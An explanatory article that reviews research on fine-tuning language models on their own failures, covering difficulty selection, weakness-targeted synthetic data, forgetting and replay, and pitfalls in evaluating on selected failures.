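They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Some runs used all the data in random order, some went from easy to hard, and some used only the easiest 50% or 60%. A reward model compared the trained models' answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo. Leaving out the hard examples helped every model on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, the larger dataset, including them lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average.

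Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations with Mistral 7B:

- Wrong labels could be the cause, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of examples. Performance still dropped.
- The hard examples could cover different topics, making the model forget the easy ones. Mixing random examples into every batch didn't help.
- The learning rate could be unsuitable for hard examples. Raising or lowering it didn't prevent the drop either.

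They concluded that the examples were beyond the models' capacity. This is supported by their finding that larger models could use more of the data. The best share of the data to use was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, about 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion.

The label test is weak evidence against mislabelling. If 30% of those hard examples had wrong labels, swapping all the labels would correct 30% and spoil the other 70%, so you would expect no improvement. Gao and colleagues' own case studies also describe the hardest examples as likely mislabelled. In one, the preferred response answers a yes-or-no question with excited chatter about the football World Cup, while the rejected response is "Yes."

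A better test swapped labels only where a reward model scored the rejected response higher. This raised Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 13.1%, while training on the easiest half of the data raised it to 28.9%. Correcting labels helped much less than dropping hard examples, although the reward model may have missed many errors.

Dropping hard examples can also make a model worse at maths. Training on the easiest half lowered all four models' GSM8K scores by 0.8 to 15.9 points compared with ordinary DPO. Mistral had the largest drop, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing maths examples and Mistral's tendency to give answers in the wrong format. Adding back the next 10% of examples raised its score to 28.6%. A model may therefore need examples for maths that would be considered too hard for general chat.

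It's also unclear how far the result applies to instruction tuning. DPO trains the model to tell two responses apart, and the difference may be too subtle for it. In instruction tuning, the model learns to copy a complete good response, which may be easier. But the maths experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and also favoured fairly easy problems.

### Failed problems as a guide to easier ones

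A problem that is too hard can still show what a model needs to practise. *SwS* builds on this idea, using reinforcement learning on maths problems with known answers. The model tries each problem several times, and the training compares the attempts. With $r_i$ as the reward for attempt $i$, each attempt gets a weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get positive weights and the failures get negative ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so there is nothing to learn from. (Instruction tuning doesn't have this limitation, because it learns from the reference response.)

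*SwS* therefore uses failed problems as seeds for new ones. It first trains the model on an ordinary problem set and records its accuracy $a_t$ on each problem in every pass. A problem counts as a weakness if

$$\max_t a_t < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{slope}(a_1, \dots, a_T) < 0.$$

A problem counts only if the model has never reached 50% accuracy on it and its accuracy is falling. A problem on which accuracy rises from 10% to 40% doesn't count, because ordinary training is already working.

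A larger model extracts the concepts from the failed problems and recombines them into new problems within the same area of maths. Areas with more failures get more new problems. A reasoning model writes several answers to each new problem, and *SwS* keeps the problem only if at least half of the answers agree. From these, it keeps only those that the target model solves 25% to 75% of the time.

This lower limit also removes many wrong reference answers. The target model rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the reference, so a problem with a wrong reference usually has a pass rate near zero. The limit would remove most of the 300 wrong references in the earlier example. It would also remove facts the model doesn't know and problems it can't yet solve, leaving mostly problems it solves unreliably.

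With 40,000 new problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.7 on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 46.7 after the same number of steps on the original problems. The gain was 7.7 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 2.5 for one with 3 billion. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from targeting the models' failures and how much came from having more problems. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of targeting by comparing 40,000 existing problems similar to the 7-billion-parameter model's failures with 40,000 random ones from the same collection. The targeted problems gave better results, while the model soon mastered the random ones and stopped learning from them.

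The best difficulty depended on how long the model was trained. The researchers tried new problems the model solved 5 to 7 times out of 8, 3 to 5 times, or 1 to 4 times. The easiest problems gave the fastest gains but soon stopped helping, while the hardest kept helping the longest. This partly contradicts Gao and colleagues, but even the hardest group contained only problems the model could sometimes solve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several other methods also favour problems of moderate difficulty. One of them, SPEED-RL, makes a few attempts at each problem to estimate the pass rate before using more compute on it.

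### Should the data fit the model?

The opposite view is that a model learns best from data to which it already assigns high probability. The low-perplexity examples in the RICO experiments support this view. Zhang and colleagues also improved performance by training each model on the responses it assigned the highest probability, and found that training on low-probability responses to the same instructions hurt performance.

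A developer could use a model's failures to choose the instructions and its probabilities to choose the responses. For the gas bill problem, this would mean collecting several correct solutions and training on the one the model is most likely to write. This may answer the objection that easy examples teach little, since the model still fails on the chosen instructions.

The solutions have to be checked for errors first. If the model tends to ignore the absent tenant, it may assign a higher probability to a response that also ignores the tenant than to a correct one. Choosing by probability alone could then strengthen the error.

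This approach works best when the model can do the task but not reliably, because it probably already gives some correct solutions a reasonable probability. If the task is far beyond the model, it may give every correct solution a low probability, and picking the likeliest won't help much. It would be better to start with an easier version of the task, such as a schedule for three flats instead of 40.

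## Can training on weaknesses harm the rest of the model?

Yes, a model can lose abilities it had before the training, and it can also look improved when it isn't. People use "overfitting to weaknesses" for at least four different problems, and a test for one can miss the others.

| Problem | Invented example | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the failed examples | The model learns that the £60 gas bill splits into £24, £24 and £12, but still can't split a £75 bill | New versions of the trained questions |
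| Forgetting strengths | Bill-splitting examples replace emails in the training data, and the model's emails get worse | Questions that the model answered well before training |
| Chasing an out-of-date list | The developer keeps adding bill-splitting examples after the model has learned to split bills | A fresh diagnosis of the current model before each round |
| Testing on the selected failures | The developer reports the score on the same bills that the model failed | Failures that the developer set aside before diagnosing or training |

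### Memorising the failed examples

Failure-driven training sets are often small, so developers can train on them several times. The model sees the same response to each failed instruction on every pass, and may memorise the response without learning the skill. Suppose a model gets 95% of the bills it was trained on right, but its accuracy on similar new bills has risen only from 58% to 60%. Most of its improvement on the trained bills is then memorisation.

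Testing a model on new questions doesn't detect all of the damage. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a model on repeated copies of the same solutions and then on other material. The model lost an extra 13.1 points during the later training. Giving the model a new correct solution each time it saw a question prevented this extra loss, so a developer could ask the teacher model for several different solutions to each failed question. It also makes sense to retest the repaired skill after the next round of training.

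### Forgetting what the model did well

Suppose a developer can train on 1,000 examples, and the model fails on 30% of the pool. A random set would contain about 700 examples that the model already handles, while a set chosen only from failures would contain none. Those 700 examples help the model keep its existing skills, even though they are wasted under the necessity argument. In MoDS, only the seed set serves this purpose.

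*RECALL* (2026) found that when robot-control models were fine-tuned only on newly collected recovery data, their success on tasks they could already do collapsed, and their overall success fell far below its starting level. With the old data mixed back in, one model succeeded at 95.6% of the tasks it already knew and 49.2% of the tasks that the new data covered.

Mixing in old data, known as replay, can also protect a skill that the model learned by drilling. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, replacing 6.25% of each batch with the model's earlier training texts reduced the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. Replay helped less in two harsher tests, where it reduced the loss by 89% and 46%.

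A developer who no longer has the old training data can use the model to generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes freezing a copy of the model before each new task and sampling examples of the earlier tasks from it. This eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four simple tasks, such as adding and sorting, one after another. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), approximate replay cut forgetting to about a third. Adding a light penalty on changes to the model cut forgetting to less than a seventh, and the model still learned the new material as well as with standard fine-tuning.

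A model can forget how to answer some questions without its average score falling. If 40 of 1,000 answers change from wrong to right and another 40 change from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore tracks individual prompts during reinforcement learning, and gives examples in which replaying successful attempts helped a model keep solving prompts it had already learned. A regression test, which repeats questions the model used to answer well, should count newly wrong answers separately.

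### How weaknesses change during training

The clearest study of weaknesses that change during training is *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025), which uses image classifiers trained on computer-generated pictures. Whenever accuracy on real photographs stopped improving, the researchers generated new pictures that the current classifier was uncertain about and added them to the training set. On a task with 100 kinds of object, 400,000 pictures matched the best accuracy they got from 3 million generated in advance.

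As the classifier learned, different kinds of pictures became hard for it. Early on, the generator produced school buses in odd colours or shades of grey. Later it produced buses with unusual shapes or seen from unusual angles.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tracked pictures that the classifier got wrong when they were added. The classifier made fewer errors on these pictures both earlier in training and after training on them. The researchers conclude that difficulty changes over time, but the way they selected the pictures accounts for part of this pattern. The error rate at selection is 100% by definition, so it can only be the same or lower at any other time.

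Their theory gives a better reason to expect old lists to lose value. Suppose a classifier with weights $w_s$ selects an example $x$ as hard if it lies close to the decision boundary:

$$|x^\top w_s| \le \xi.$$

Training on the selected examples changes the weights to $\hat{w}$, which moves the boundary. If $w_s = (1, 0)$ and $x = (0.1, 2)$, then $x^\top w_s = 0.1$, so the example is close to the boundary and looks hard. If training changes the weights to $\hat{w} = (0.8, 0.6)$, the same example scores 1.28 and is no longer close to the boundary, but another example may be.

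Selecting only the hardest examples also did harm. When the researchers picked the 130,000 most uncertain pictures from larger and larger pools, accuracy rose and then fell. They suspect the most extreme pictures included harmful outliers.

Some newer methods repeat the diagnosis as the model changes. Yuan and Qian's Forge writes examples only for the kinds of failure that have appeared since the last batch. *RePair* (2026), which trains models to match pictures with captions, looks for new failures after each model update. In one test, two extra rounds raised the share of pictures matched to the right caption from 62.64% to 63.02% and then 63.11%. The second round added 4,200 examples for this task, down from 11,100 in the first, which suggests that there was less left to fix.

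*BehaviorPilot* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, has a formula for updating the training mix. After each round, it measures the success rate $s_k$ for each behaviour $k$ on a fixed validation set. It then divides a budget of $B$ new training tasks in proportion to the failure rates:

$$Q_k = B \cdot \frac{1 - s_k}{\sum_j (1 - s_j)}.$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of email tasks, 60% of contract tasks and 30% of bill tasks. If 1,200 new training tasks are divided in proportion to failure rates, emails get 100, contracts get 400 and bills get 700. If success on bills then rises to 70% and the other rates stay the same, the next split is 150, 600 and 450. Emails keep a small share, which gives them some protection against forgetting. But a skill that the model can't learn would keep getting a large share, so a developer should also limit the share given to skills that don't improve.

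### Testing on the failures used for selection

A model can seem to improve on its failures without any fine-tuning. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. It fails about 500 on the first attempt, and if the developer asks those 500 again, it gets about 250 right, so its score on them rises from 0% to about 50%. The developer can measure this effect by retesting the model on the failed questions before fine-tuning it. If the developer then trains on those questions, the score may also rise because the model has memorised the answers.

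The solution is to set some failures aside at the start. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes a way to do this for a model that reads text, tables and formulas in documents. The team first finds examples where several other models mostly agree on the answer but its own model's answers vary between attempts. It splits these examples into a training set and a frozen validation set before any diagnosis. Everything from the same document stays on one side of the split, along with near-duplicates and any synthetic examples based on it. If one table from a tax form was in the training set and another was in the validation set, the model could do well on validation just by learning that form.

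The team diagnoses and imitates only the training failures. It also keeps the validation documents out of the ordinary training data and runs a separate regression test. But it uses the validation set to choose between recipes and decide when to stop, so it doesn't treat it as a final test. If a developer tries 20 recipes and keeps the best, that recipe's validation score will probably be partly luck. The final score has to come from questions that weren't used to make those decisions.

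### A single round at Huawei

*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group from Huawei and Queen's University repaired a model that was already in use. The group wanted the 7-billion-parameter model to write better code without losing other abilities. Its training mixture had about 650,000 code examples, and a patch of new data could replace at most 2% of them. The final patch had 9,697 examples, or about 1.5%. To be accepted, a patch had to improve scores on two coding benchmarks without lowering scores on two maths tests by more than one point.

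They looked for failures among 65 tasks from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They ran the model three times with three attempts per task, and kept only the tasks where all nine attempts failed. This left 43 tasks, but the model might still be able to solve some of them occasionally, since it has a 13% chance of failing all nine attempts at a task it solves 20% of the time.

A language model then listed the concepts behind each failure, such as dynamic programming, and a generator wrote 41,280 new problems based on them. After the researchers removed near-copies and had a judge model check the rest, 4,064 remained.

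Getting solutions was harder. With up to four attempts per problem, the teacher model produced only 3,412 usable solutions, covering 1,044 problems. Some problems had example test cases that contradicted the instructions. On others, the teacher kept rechecking the constraints and never wrote a working program. The researchers generated new test cases and put a list of the constraints at the start of the teacher's reasoning. With the same limit of four attempts, the teacher then produced 9,697 solutions to 2,699 problems and used 28% fewer tokens per attempt on average.

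"Usable" only meant that the solution was valid Python code. Running every program against tests would have taken too many resources, so some of the solutions could be wrong. About a third of the problems still had no solution, so the patch over-represents problems the teacher can handle. The hardest problems, which may have been closest to the model's original failures, were probably the most likely to be left out.

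For a controlled test, the researchers made two patches of 3,412 examples, one with the original solutions and the other with a sample of the improved ones. They either added each patch to a training mixture of 269,198 examples or used it to replace duplicates and alternative responses in the mixture. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench tasks solved on the first attempt. The researchers hadn't used this benchmark to find failures.

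| Patch | Added to the mixture | Replacing other examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.64 | 42.64 |
| Original solutions | 43.75 | 47.18 |
| Improved solutions | 49.39 | 48.75 |

The score rose by 6.11 points when the improved solutions replaced other examples. This result is for the 3,412-example patch, not the full patch of 9,697 that went into use. The CodeForces score also rose, from 12.60% to 15.19%, but that is weaker evidence because the failures came from the same tasks.

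Both patches targeted the same failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether targeting helped. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Adding the original solutions raised the score by 1.1 points, while replacing other examples with them raised it by 4.5. It's hard to see why removing a few thousand mostly redundant examples would make so much difference. The researchers tested each trained model 16 times but trained only one per condition, so the gap may just reflect variation between training runs. The improved solutions raised the score by more than 6 points both ways, which makes their gain less doubtful.

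The maths scores showed no sign of harm. The AIME score rose from 53.33% to 57.78%, and the MATH score fell from 93.33% to 93.00%. But the AIME scores are consistent with 30 problems attempted three times each, so each answer is worth 1.1 points. A single extra mistake would exceed the one-point limit, and a harmful patch could pass by luck. The maths tests also can't detect damage to other skills, such as writing emails.

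### Repeated rounds with Pioneer Agent

The risks grow when developers repeat the process. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves smaller models with little human help. The system groups a model's failures, uses new questions to check that each weakness is real, then writes training examples and retrains the model. Performance typically improved for two to four rounds and then fell, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on increasingly narrow data.

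In one case, the system worked on a model that sorts requests into 30 categories, such as "translate" and "change language". The model got 84.9% of 2,999 requests right and the other 453 wrong. After training on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of those 453 right. The system then added 17 examples aimed at two of the remaining mistakes, but accuracy on the same 453 requests fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system went back to the earlier version.

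That drop is only about four requests, so it could easily be due to chance. The headline improvement from 84.9% to 99.3% is also misleading, because it compares a score on all the requests with a score on only the failures. The training data also included corrected examples from those failures, so the second score doesn't show how well the model would do on new requests.

A longer run on science questions also fits the pattern only partly. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the sixth of 11 rounds, and the last five rounds scored between 68.7% and 72.4%. But those rounds also tried different training settings, so narrow data isn't the only possible cause. The highest of several noisy scores is also usually partly luck, so the scores after it tend to look like a decline. And the system retrains from the original base model each round, so any harm from earlier rounds can carry over only through the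 dataset and settings.

A spam filter is a clearer example of how fixing one weakness can create another. When the system added spam examples, the model caught more spam but also flagged some genuine messages. The system then added genuine messages that looked like spam. Over three rounds, it added 55 examples to 4,458, and the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, rose from 0.983 to 0.997.

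Training on failures collected from a model in use can also harm it. In a simulation, Atreja and colleagues added altered questions and wrong corrections to the logs of a maths model. A copy retrained on everything fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first noisy batch, while Pioneer Agent's copy improved from 75.9% to 77.6%. In a separate test where every example had a correct label, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%. A model trained only on clean problems, with none of the logged failures, scored 71.2%, or about six fewer correct answers out of 572, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the failures.

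When the system repairs a model it has already fine-tuned, it adds replay data equal to 10% to 20% of the earlier training set. It also rejects an update if more than two previously correct answers become wrong, and repeats the check on the test set from the previous version. Atreja and colleagues claim that performance therefore never falls from one round to the next, but the checks don't guarantee this. The two new errors allowed per round can add up, and a mistake fixed three rounds ago could return unnoticed. Samples can also miss damage. In a sample of 198 requests that the request-sorting model used to get right, it got one wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.4%, or about 60 of all 2,546 such requests.

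### When weak skills get weaker

A model that writes its own training questions may improve where it is already strong and get worse where it is weak. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for Llama 3 8B in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They had the model write new maths questions in the style of existing ones and fine-tuned it on the growing collection. It improved on questions about data and money but got worse at algebra and scheduling. Its overall accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, from 78.3% to 78.0% after five rounds.

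Part of the explanation could be that the model mostly writes questions about things it already does well. Luo and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simplified linear model. If its features are uncorrelated and the number of examples is fixed, the expected error is proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{v^*_k}{v_k},$$

where $v^*_k$ is the variance of feature $k$ in the test data and $v_k$ is its variance in the training data. With two features that both have a variance of 1 everywhere, the sum is 2. If the training variance rises to 1.9 for one feature and falls to 0.1 for the other, the sum is 10.5. The neglected feature adds far more error than the favoured one removes. This would apply equally to a training set of nothing but failures, which neglects the model's strengths.

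Their method, KITE, tries to direct the new questions towards weak skills. It uses a model from educational testing called DINA, which assumes that a student has either mastered a skill or not. Let $\alpha_k$ be 1 if the language model has mastered skill $k$, and let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if question $j$ requires it. Then

$$\eta_j = \prod_k \alpha_k^{q_{jk}}, \qquad P(\text{correct on } j) = (1 - s)^{\eta_j}\, g^{\,1 - \eta_j}.$$

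If the language model has mastered every skill the question needs, $\eta_j$ is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is $1 - s$. Otherwise the chance is $g$. Luo and colleagues set both $s$ and $g$ to 0.1, so the chances are 90% and 10%. They then use the model's answers to estimate the probability that it has mastered each skill.

DINA handles mixed questions better than the simple accuracy in CDS. In the earlier example, CDS gave addition a score of 60% because the model failed the four addition questions that also required proportions. With equal starting odds, DINA gives a probability of over 99.9% that the model has mastered addition and about 0.02% that it has mastered proportions.

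But DINA can exaggerate small changes. For questions that need only one skill, each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. A model that gets 11 out of 20 right therefore has a 99% probability of mastery, while one that gets 9 right has a 1% probability. Some of the reported gap between strong and weak skills could come from this scoring method. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a rough guide, not a calibrated measurement.

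### How KITE chooses new questions

KITE has the target model write questions that require its weak skills. To make the questions more varied, it raises the chance of sampling less likely tokens. It samples each token with probability proportional to $p \cdot r^{0.75}$, where $p$ is the model's original probability for the token and $r$ is the token's rank, with 1 being the most likely. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 45%, 38% and 17%.

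It writes 2,000 candidate questions per round and keeps 500. To choose them, it has the model answer each question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers $h_i$, and the similarity of two answers is

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each answer also gets a weight $w_i$, proportional to $e^{0.8\,\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The weights add up to 1, so unlikely answers count for less. Luo and colleagues define the uncertainty score as the entropy of a matrix, which simplifies to

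$$U = -\log \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K_{ij}^2.$$

Suppose the weights are equal, and $K_{ij}$ is 1 when answers $i$ and $j$ mean the same and 0 otherwise. If all ten answers agree on how to split the gas bill, $U$ is 0. If five ignore the absent tenant and five don't, $U$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If all ten have different meanings, $U$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.30.

KITE drops the 20% of questions with the lowest scores and the 20% with the highest. Questions with low scores are probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong about them. Questions with high scores are probably too hard. Keeping the middle band is similar to selecting questions with moderate pass rates, as *SwS* does, but doesn't require a known answer. However, KITE may throw out questions the model gets confidently wrong, even though these are real failures.

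The published formula sets $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance between the ten answers, so doubling every distance leaves the score unchanged. Ten rewordings of one answer could then look as uncertain as ten different answers. Using one value of $\sigma^2$ for all questions would avoid this.

### What KITE gained

Every version of the experiment kept the original human-written data and retrained from the same base model each round. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average score on four tests of maths, science and reasoning. The results for trained models are from after the fifth round.

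| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.45 |
| Human data only | 44.55 |
| Human data and ordinary new questions | 43.66 |
| Human data and weakness-guided questions (CDS) | 44.57 |
| KITE without weakness profiling | 43.2 |
| KITE without the change to token probabilities | 44.9 |
| KITE, keeping the least uncertain 60% | 44.6 |
| KITE, keeping the most uncertain 60% | 44.7 |
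| Full KITE | 45.23 |

Ordinary new questions cancelled out most of the benefit of the human data. Weakness-guided questions avoided that harm, but their average of 44.57 was only 0.02 above that of human data alone. Full KITE raised the average by another 0.66, to 45.23. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because KITE also changes the token probabilities, and without that change it averaged 44.9.

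Removing weakness profiling lowered KITE's score the most, to 43.2, which is below the starting model's score. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is useful evidence for targeting weaknesses. But it applies to questions that the model writes for itself, which may be more likely to drift towards its strengths than questions from a teacher or an existing dataset.

KITE had the highest average score for all five models that Luo and colleagues tested, beating the best alternative by 0.6 to 0.9 points. They consider the gains most reliable on GSM8K and don't claim a significant improvement on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With a smaller Llama model, scores kept rising for nine rounds, though by less each time. They didn't retest the individual skills after training with KITE, so we don't know whether algebra and scheduling recovered.

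The model wrote the questions, but a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checked the answers and replaced the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues argue that these corrections can't explain KITE's lead, because the other methods for creating data used the same checker. However, KITE selects questions on which the model's answers disagree, so gpt-5-mini probably had more mistakes to correct. KITE's lead may come partly from this extra help.

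### Safeguards

A developer who wants to fix bill-splitting without spoiling the emails could combine the safeguards from these studies:

1. Set aside some of the failures before diagnosing them, along with any near-copies, and keep a separate final test.
2. Test each remaining failure several times and train only on weaknesses that persist.
3. Keep some of the old data in the mixture, and use several different solutions to each failed question.
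4. Check the model's existing skills after training, and return to the previous version if they have declined.
5. Diagnose the new model before writing more data, and stop when the score on the set-aside failures levels off.

Replay has the strongest support, because several studies compared training with and without it. The exact amounts are less certain. Huawei's 2% limit and Pioneer Agent's 10% to 20% of replay data are practical choices that neither study compared with other amounts.

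Regression tests also need to be larger than those in these studies. Suppose training turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls by one point. The standard error of that change is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$ for $n$ questions, so a developer needs about 2,000 questions for the drop to be two standard errors. Repeating a small test helps much less than adding questions. Rajbahadur and colleagues ran their 65 CodeForces tasks 16 times, and the 95% confidence interval for the improved model was still 8.75% to 22.40%.
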